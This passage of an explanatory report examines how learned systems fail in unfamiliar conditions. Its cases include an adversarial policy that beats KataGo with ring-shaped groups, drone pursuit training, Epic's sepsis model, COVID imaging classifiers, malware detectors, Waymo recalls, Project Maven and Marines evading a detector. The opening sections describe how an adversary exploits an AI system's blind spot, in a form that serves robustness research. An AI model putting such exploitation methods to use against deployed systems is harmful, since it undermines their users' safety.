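The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed a stone or two to break it, without changing who was winning or which groups could survive. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the positions very differently. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge whether ring-shaped groups are safe, and that such groups are normally very rare.

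More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The table gives the adversary's results against the latest version, without the rule on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move each time.

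The adversary is otherwise a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not from general skill.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are normally far too strong for any human. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies. A Go expert on the team learned the tactic from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a public server, a customised version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost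 certain to win. Other people have since used the tactic against several more programs.

### Quantity and variety of data

KataGo had trained on about 56.6 million games, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. The adversary learned to beat it in only 1.01 million. Those games took longer to produce, though, because KataGo searched deeply in the later ones, and the adversary's training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

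KataGo's training also varied the board size, the scoring rules and the compensation for the player who moves second. But in every game, both players were versions of KataGo, and neither had an incentive to build a position that only a player with KataGo's blind spot would misjudge. More self-play would mostly have added similar games, and a Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass in those games would not have helped anyone anticipate the adversary's tactics. KataGo's developers have since added ring positions to its training, with mixed results.

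Unfamiliar play can succeed without being clever. One earlier version of KataGo, playing without search or the rule on passing, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random and passed whenever that would win. An even earlier and much weaker version resisted the cyclic attack better than the latest one, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring.

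### A drone that couldn't catch a hovering target

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained two equally agile drones in simulation, a pursuer with a net and an evader. Each learned by playing against the latest version of the other. Training took two billion time steps of a hundredth of a second, or about 230 days of simulated flight.

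They then tested the pursuer against its training partner and two simpler evaders, and compared it with two hand-written guidance rules. One rule steers the pursuer straight at the target, and the other, adapted from missile guidance, also accounts for the target's motion. The table gives the percentage of targets caught within ten seconds in an arena 40 metres wide.

| Evader | Learned pursuer | Straight at target | Missile-style rule |
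|---|---|---|---|
| Learned evader | 66.5 | 24.6 | 49.2 |
| Scripted evader that flees | 34.0 | 15.9 | 68.8 |
| Hovering target | 20.7 | 100 | 97.5 |

The learned pursuer did best against the most agile evader and worst against a hovering target, where it ran out of time in 74% of trials. Against the scripted evader, it crashed in 42% of trials. Gavin and colleagues also saw agents fail, sometimes by crashing, when an opponent flew erratically. They conclude that the pursuer had overfitted to an evader that always tried to escape, so it had learned to expect sudden moves that a hovering target never made.

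A second pursuer, trained in an arena 8 metres wide, caught 90.7% of hovering targets. Gavin and colleagues suggest that evaders with less room were more often nearly still during training. The shorter distances could also explain the result, so the catch rate is weak evidence about the cause.

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. One of its training methods gave a pursuer more practice against the opponents that were difficult for it. But the method used a single score for targets that hovered, circled or flew figures of eight, so success against the moving targets also reduced practice against hovering ones. Its pursuers caught hovering targets less often than pursuers that practised against all opponents equally. This gap disappeared when the researchers reserved a share of the practice for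 hovering targets, which supports the idea that the pursuers had lacked practice against them.

### Training against many opponents

A common response to overfitting is to keep earlier opponents in a pool and train against all of them. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three pursuers in three ways and tested them against several evaders. The table gives the percentage of evaders caught.

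| Pursuers' training opponents | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest pursuers | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted evader | 65.2 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Latest evader only | 69.3 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Pool of past evaders | 88.1 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The pursuers trained against only one scripted evader crashed in 84.3% of trials against the evader in the last column. The pool-trained pursuers did best throughout, but their 88.4% result overstates how well they handle unfamiliar evaders, because the evader they faced came from their own training run. Their 93.3% result is better evidence, though it was against a weaker evader.

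Sánchez Roncero and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each drone against opponents produced by the other training methods. They scored each method by the lower of its success rates as pursuer and as evader. Training against a pool of opponents, with extra practice against the difficult ones, scored 0.59. Practising equally against the whole pool scored 0.40, and training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27. When they varied the starting positions more widely, the scores fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15, so even the best method was sensitive to how an encounter began.

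The experiments also included 42 flights with real drones weighing about 40 grams. The best pursuer caught a human-piloted drone in all three attempts, and the matching evader escaped a human-piloted pursuer in all three of its attempts. The human pilots gave simpler, less agile commands than the networks did, so these flights are little evidence of how the networks would do against a skilled human.

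Other results are less favourable to training against a pool of opponents. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a pursuer drone to keep another drone in view. When each drone got the same amount of training, practising against the latest opponent gave the best average results. But that average included evaders trained the same way, and in half of those pairings the pursuer faced its own training partner. Against evaders from the two pool-based methods, pursuers trained on a pool with extra practice against difficult opponents did better.

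The pursuers that practised against only the latest evader also got worse against an earlier one. A third of the way through training, they kept the evader from that stage in view 73% and 71% of the time in two runs. By the end of training, they kept that same evader in view only 54% and 43% of the time, although they kept the latest evaders in view 91% and 79% of the time.

Training against a pool of opponents also gives a program less practice against each one. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a card-game study, a program that trained against its current version won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted player, while one that trained against its earlier versions won 40.6%. The paper attributes the slightly lower win rate to a limited training budget and suggests that the pool might do better with longer training.

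*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which several game-playing agents were frozen and a new opponent was trained against each. Agents trained on populations of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but every agent eventually lost more than half its games to its new opponent.

### Hidden systems and one-off encounters

These attackers had advantages that an enemy in the field may lack. KataGo's developers publish its networks, so Wang and colleagues could query a copy freely and play a million games against it without penalty, and the copy never changed in response. An attack can be quite specific to one version. As the passing adversary specialised in the latest KataGo, its success rate against an earlier version fell to about 22%. Defenders can therefore make attacks harder to find by keeping a system secret and updating it often.

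In another of the poker tests in *When Actions Disappear*, the adversary also did more damage when it had more information about the defender. The player's average score was −2.30 when the adversary used private information, −1.71 when it used only public information, and −0.98 when actions disappeared at random. Even with only public information, the adversary did much more damage than random removal.

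Secrecy also doesn't prevent an attacker from practising on a similar system. Even a 3.5% success rate against ELF OpenGo would give the adversary about a 51% chance of at least one win in 20 games, if each game were an independent attempt. Losing the other games does it no harm, but an army that tries a new way of disguising its vehicles may lose some of them in each failed attempt, and may never learn why the attempt failed.

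A good record against human opponents is weak evidence that no such tactic exists. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held first place on the public ladder of an online strategy game for two months and beat the strongest human players. This shows that a program trained by self-play can cope with many unfamiliar opponents. But people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. Few ordinary players will lose thousands of games to look for a flaw, because they are trying to win the next game.

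Repeated encounters can also help the defender. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play. This record helped it exploit weak opponents of types absent from its training. In a single encounter, the defender has no such record and must rely on its training, while the attacker must rely on what it has learned from other systems.

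## Records of classifiers and vehicles in use

Records of automated systems used by hospitals, security teams and robotaxi companies include changes in conditions that an experimenter might never have tried, such as a power cut across a third of a city. But the cause of a failure is often uncertain. When a warning model does badly in a new hospital, the patients, laboratory routines and doctors' habits may all differ from those behind the training data, and nobody can rerun the year with only one of them changed.

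A bad result in use can have causes other than distribution shift. The model may have been inaccurate from the start, and its developers' tests may have been too weak to reveal the problem. Or the model may work as intended while the people and software around it handle its output badly.

### A sepsis warning model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only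 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with values from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it. The table shows the results when each system sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

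| Health system | Visits with sepsis (%) | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients with sepsis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1 | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4 | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5 | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8 | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but 80% of its flagged patients didn't have sepsis, mainly because sepsis is rare there. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, about half the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The thresholds also show that a score of 30 means something different in Michigan than at Emory, even after local tuning.

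The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all cases.

Using a model can also change the data it is evaluated on. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The effect is probably small here, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, and the old version had already been triggering alerts.

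Distribution shift alone can't explain the original model's weakness. Wong and colleagues ran it silently on the same patients as the new version, and it did worse in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. One likely fault is that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly recognised patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, while the original's performance fell.

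Better design therefore probably explains much of the improvement, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of local tuning, because no hospital ran the new version without tuning it. The remaining differences between hospitals look more like distribution shift. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, and worse in specialist centres, where patients were sicker and often developed sepsis later in their stay.

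Even an accurate model can be hard to use on a ward. If nurses responded to every score above the threshold, they would check 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the workload but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

### Early COVID-19 image classifiers

Sepsis is common enough to provide plenty of training data, but developers urgently building models for COVID-19 had very few images. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the first wave of attempts in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19 Using Chest Radiographs and CT Scans*. Their search found 2,212 papers from 2020. They examined in detail the 62 that passed their quality screening and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

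Many teams took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their comparison images from another. One popular comparison set contained X-rays of children aged one to five, whereas most of the COVID-19 patients were adults. A classifier can separate those two groups by body size and score very well without detecting the disease. Some public collections also contained copies of images from other collections, so a team that combined several could have the same image in both its training set and its test set.

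The problem resembles the one in Shaya's radar experiment, where the background helped to identify the vehicle. In a hospital, the same machine X-rays adults with and without COVID-19, so the link between disease and image collection disappears. The developers created this distribution shift when they assembled the data. A test on adults with and without the disease from one new hospital could have exposed the fault before anyone used the classifier. Poor original testing is therefore the best explanation, and scarcity contributed by pushing teams to combine whatever images they could find.

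### Intrusion and malware detection

Computer security has far more data than early COVID-19 research did, but the data go out of date. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, found distribution shift in standard datasets for both network intrusion detection and malware identification. The shift was easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

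Old examples lose value because both attacks and harmless activity change. Attackers rewrite their programs to get past detectors, and they abandon methods that rely on a flaw once software companies have fixed it. If an office starts using a new video-call service, its normal traffic may look unusual to a detector trained the year before.

Steier and colleagues recommend dividing a dataset into segments to measure how fast this happens. For example, a developer can train a detector on January's data and test it on data from each later month. The rate at which accuracy falls gives a data decay rate, which the developer can use to estimate how long a detector will last before it needs complete retraining. They also recommend standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test compares two samples of one measurement, such as packet size, and finds the largest difference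 between them in the share of values below any given level. It needs no labels, so it can give an early warning, but it will miss a concept shift that leaves the measurements unchanged.

Discarding old data leaves less to train on, and Steier and colleagues point out that this limits how well a detector can perform. For example, suppose a team collects 10,000 labelled examples a month, and each example loses 20% of its remaining value every month. This month's examples are worth 10,000 fresh ones, last month's 8,000, the month before's 6,400, and so on. The total approaches 50,000 fresh examples, however many years the archive covers. To raise that limit, the team has to collect examples faster or find features of attacks that change more slowly.

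In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues used 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period to test three published malware classifiers, training them on the first year and testing them on the next two. The classifiers did much worse than their published results, some of which had been close to perfect, and they generally became less accurate as the apps got newer.

Earlier researchers had often split their apps at random, so a classifier could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Such a test measures how well the classifier recognises new copies of known threats, but users need protection from threats that don't exist yet. Many earlier test sets also contained far too much malware. If a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps, 99% of its alarms are correct when half the apps are malware, 91% when 10% are, and 48%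 when 1% are.

The evidence for distribution shift is stronger here than in the medical cases, because the researchers kept each classifier fixed and changed only the date of the test. But part of the gap between the published scores and the later ones comes from flaws in the original tests. Pendlebury and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by retraining the classifiers on a small number of newer apps, chosen because the classifiers had labeled them with low confidence. An expert has to label those apps before retraining, and attackers can do damage in the meantime.

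### Robotaxis and school buses

Robotaxi records are unusually detailed because US companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the only remedy is a software update. Most of the recent reports concern Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless cars. A robotaxi combines learned components with rules, maps and remote staff, so a driving error doesn't by itself show that a learned component failed.

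In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour and no collisions.

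School buses hadn't changed, so this wasn't a shift in the outside world. The feature that made the cars give way was also old, and it had worked without this problem until it received predictions from the new method. This suggests that the two parts of the software were badly integrated. Companies commonly use neural networks to predict other drivers' movements, but Waymo doesn't say whether the new method was learned, or whether its predictions were less accurate than the old ones. The fix gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way.

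Waymo had updated every car by 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. The agency is now investigating whether the update was an adequate remedy.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers aren't a high standard for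 comparison in this situation.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

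A system that passes every test with one car and one dark signal can still fail in this way during a power cut. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises that to 40 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes for an answer.

Waymo says it set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The shift was therefore in the number of simultaneous requests, and the weak point was the arrangement between cars and staff. The cars' uncertainty may have come from a learned component, but a car that requests help in an unusual situation hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. This should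 shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the protection the checks provided.

### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars with software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before a flood exposed it. Since the car had detected the water, the main fault was its response. Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high flood risk while it worked on a permanent remedy.

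Incidents in freeway construction zones are better evidence of a failure to recognise something unusual. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its cars drove into these zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A failure to recognise the zone would probably involve learned perception, but the report doesn't establish how often this happened. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, for a 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains, is just as vague. It attributes the collisions either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded.

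The construction-zone incidents came in clusters. The Washington Times (2026) lists one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars with the same software can repeat one mistake wherever the same conditions occur, whereas 13 human drivers would probably make different mistakes in different places. The 13 incidents therefore provide less evidence about the range of situations that cause trouble than 13 independent failures would. Clustering also means that a fleet can go weeks without an incident and then have several in a day.

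Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of NHTSA's recall summary. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. The new recall covers all 4,488 cars, and Waymo is still working on a remedy.

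Lane closures vary in their arrangements of cones, signs and police cars. In one of the recent incidents, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic behind them. An update that handles the layouts seen in spring could easily miss others in autumn, which would fit non-repetition as well as the curse of rarity. However, the public records don't describe the training data or compare the layouts, so a poor remedy could also explain why the problem returned.

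Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision linked to a second recall in November. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The correct action then depended on what the car had seen a moment earlier. Waymo completed an update on 6 November but hasn't said which component was responsible.

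### Crash rates and rare failures

These failures occurred in a fleet with a good overall safety record. In September 2026 Waymo said that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to Rivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites an earlier comparison in which the company reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

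A system can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in unusual conditions. Most driving is ordinary, so a system that handles it better than people do can have a much lower crash rate than they do, even if it handles closed lanes worse. The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they were not counted as crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

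The crash rate also covers only the driving that Waymo allows. When the company keeps its cars off freeways or flood-prone roads, it removes conditions that the cars handle badly. This makes passengers safer, but a falling crash rate therefore doesn't prove that the software has learned to cope with those conditions.

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers in a rare situation requires knowing how often each encounters it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the document that opened the school-bus investigation, was based on a single media report, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. School districts in Austin and Atlanta later counted 25 violations between them. But the public records don't include the number of stopped school buses or closed lanes that the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate in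 either situation.

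## Military reports from exercises and war

US regulators publish the dates and places of many robotaxi failures, but armies publish far less about failures of their own systems. War is the standard example of a field with sparse, non-repeating data because large wars are few and armies fight each one with different equipment. Most of the records are secret, and the enemy has good reason to make old records misleading.

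In the dissertation *War Machine Learning* (2026), Vasankari, a naval officer turned AI specialist, calls military data both abundant and scarce. Sensors produce vast quantities of it, but armed forces keep many systems off the internet, split their data between organisations, and often lose recordings after one use. If they store an analyst's conclusion without the raw image, nobody can later check the label. The hard drives on American P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft used to be wiped after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the Pentagon's best-known AI programme.

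An enemy can also distort the record before a war begins. In an example from Vasankari's dissertation, an attacker gradually raises the background noise that a radar receives. The radar's detection threshold rises with it, so aircraft can get closer before the radar detects them. Misleading doctrine, unusual exercises and peacetime camouflage can similarly distort a classifier's training data. Vasankari points out that medical data are different because patients and hospitals usually want the same thing.

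Some military failures have simpler causes. In one of the dissertation's six studies, image-recognition models failed on sonar images because the sensor data were poor. Poor data would remain a problem even if the enemy never changed anything and the navy had recorded every kind of object many times. In the dissertation's work on reinforcement learning, by contrast, a lack of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to transfer learned tactics to the real world.

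### The Air Force target recogniser

The most quoted military case rests on a few remarks by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported them in December 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) relayed the story that month. An experimental program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

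The 90% was the program's own confidence, and the 25% was its accuracy in the new conditions. For the original conditions, Defense One reports only that the program "performed well", so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown. If the program's confidence had been justified, about 10 of every 100 answers would have been wrong. Instead, about 75 were, and a user who relied on the stated confidence would have had no warning of the extra errors.

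The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so this case can't show which of them caused the failure. The angle is a plausible cause. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of failure comes from having too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others, and Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy when only the angle changed. Defense One did not name the program, say how many test images were used or report the program's accuracy under the original conditions. It is also unclear whether the program found a quarter of the missiles or whether a quarter of its detections were missiles.

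Later accounts have made the test sound more like combat. In March 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test with a second sensor.

A more favourable report came from an Army-led bombing exercise two months before Simpson's remarks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*, an Army colonel said that AI had cut a decision process from as long as five hours to one hour and improved accuracy. Each report is one officer's summary of one test, so they give little idea of how often such programs fail.

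### Maven's accuracy in new places

Project Maven, the subject of Manson's book, began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. It now supplies algorithms to the Maven Smart System, software that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. Maven has more public accuracy figures than most military classifiers.

The first two figures in the table come from a December 2017 news report that UAS Vision republished. The rest come from Bloomberg or its reporter Manson. *Point, click, destroy* gives the figures for Afghanistan and the Philippines, and Manson gave the early 2022 figures for Ukraine in an interview with The Wire China. The last two are Bloomberg figures summarised in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024).

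| Conditions | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Middle East, first days of a 2017 trial | About 60 |
| Same trial, just over a week later | About 80 |
| Afghanistan | 70 |
| Philippines | 30 or lower |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30 |
| Tanks, various types of image, 2024 | About 60 |
| Tanks in snow, 2024 | 30 |

The drops in performance are consistent with a failure to handle new conditions. In Afghanistan, people walked across dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines they walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms at first couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, or distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off.

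The rows are not comparable with one another. Some concern people in drone video, and others concern tanks in several kinds of image. The accounts call the numbers accuracy, success rates or detection scores, without defining these terms or giving the number of test images.

York reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, but gives no figure for soldiers looking at snowy images. If soldiers also do much worse in snow, part of Maven's fall from 60% to 30% comes from harder images and would remain after any amount of training on snow. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. By 2026, the figure of "30% in snow" had become "below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility" in Air Force Times.

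None of these percentages covers false alarms, which can matter more to a user searching a large area. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If it searched 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks and found 60% of them, an analyst would have to pick out 30 correct detections from about 1,000 false ones.

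Speed can still make such a system useful. In one incident, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. The Maven team later ran the same video through its software, which detected the shepherd in less than a second. But the team chose that video because a person had been slow to react, so the test can't show whether analysts or the software usually do better.

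Outsiders can't fill these gaps. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Its account of Maven's early use is less favorable than the results of the 2017 trial. In Somalia, special forces found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after the system had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

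### Marines in disguise

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Squad X to help infantry squads sense their surroundings. Its manager, Phil Root, told the writer Paul Scharre how a group of Marines had defeated one of its detection systems, and Scharre published the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The details come from Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

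For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected. The system detected none of them. Task & Purpose describes five of the eight attempts. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, audibly giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

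The Marines beat the system in one day without access to its software, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million practice games. If these were the same Marines who had supplied the training data, they also knew what it covered. The cardboard box is a particularly hard case because more images of people in more poses would not have helped the system detect someone inside it, though a human guard would have been suspicious just because the box was moving.

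The story gives no result for Marines who walked up normally on the seventh day, so the system may have been bad at detecting anyone. The sample is also small. A system with a 31% chance of detecting each disguised Marine would miss all eight about one time in 20. If each pair counts as a single attempt, a system with a 39% chance of detection per attempt would miss them all just as often.

The sensor, the false-alarm rate and the date of the test are missing too. DARPA (2019) describes a Squad X field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, which may or may not be the same test. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't indicate what AI could do in 2023. The test is better evidence of how quickly people invent new tactics than of what current detectors can do.

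### How long battlefield footage stays useful

Ukraine has millions of hours of drone video and millions of annotated frames, so sightings of individual vehicles are no longer scarce there. The usefulness of an old sighting depends on what has changed since. A tank's hull may look the same for decades, but its crew can add a net or a metal cage in an afternoon.

The Maven team retrained its algorithms on satellite images of the long column of Russian tanks that lined up on the road to Kyiv in February and March 2022. Four years later, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". But he considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they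 can do.

Matviyuk's estimate is lower than the 70% that Ukraine's defence ministry gives for its own detector. Both could be right, since the ministry's figure may cover easier targets and his may include targets that the drone found and then lost. Neither Matviyuk nor the ministry breaks the figure down by the age of the training data.

Cameras and radio links change as well as targets. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that more and more Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable to their pilot, because the enemy can jam radio signals. Some units have also lowered the resolution of the video they transmit, to make detection harder. A recogniser trained on sharper footage would have to work with these blurrier images, even if the enemy's tanks looked the same. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson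 said that nobody she had interviewed had foreseen drones on fibre-optic cables.

Outdated information can cause disaster even when no classifier makes an error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. The building had been inside a naval compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people rather than AI. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when Air Force Times published its report.

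These cases show that military data go out of date, but not how quickly. The month-by-month test that Steier and colleagues recommend for network security could measure the rate. Ukraine's archive covers more than four years of war, which is long enough to run the test across several seasons and several generations of camouflage.

### Recognising a vehicle and judging a campaign

A vehicle recogniser may label thousands of vehicles in a day, and soldiers can later check many of its labels, whereas a model that predicts a campaign's outcome makes one forecast, which may take years to check. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, but commanders still use the unvalidated ones as an aid to thinking.

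Even data from many past wars would leave some uncertainty. After enough tosses of a fair coin, an observer knows that the chance of heads is 50%, but still can't predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. Their title refers to the oracle who told King Croesus that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. The forecast would have counted as correct whichever side won, and the empire he destroyed was his own.

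Some military planning lies between these two tasks. In a US Air Force experiment, staff officers and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The officers wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Freedberg, in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Planners can often catch such mistakes by calculation, for example by checking that an aircraft has enough fuel, but they can't calculate whether the enemy will give up once the targets are destroyed.

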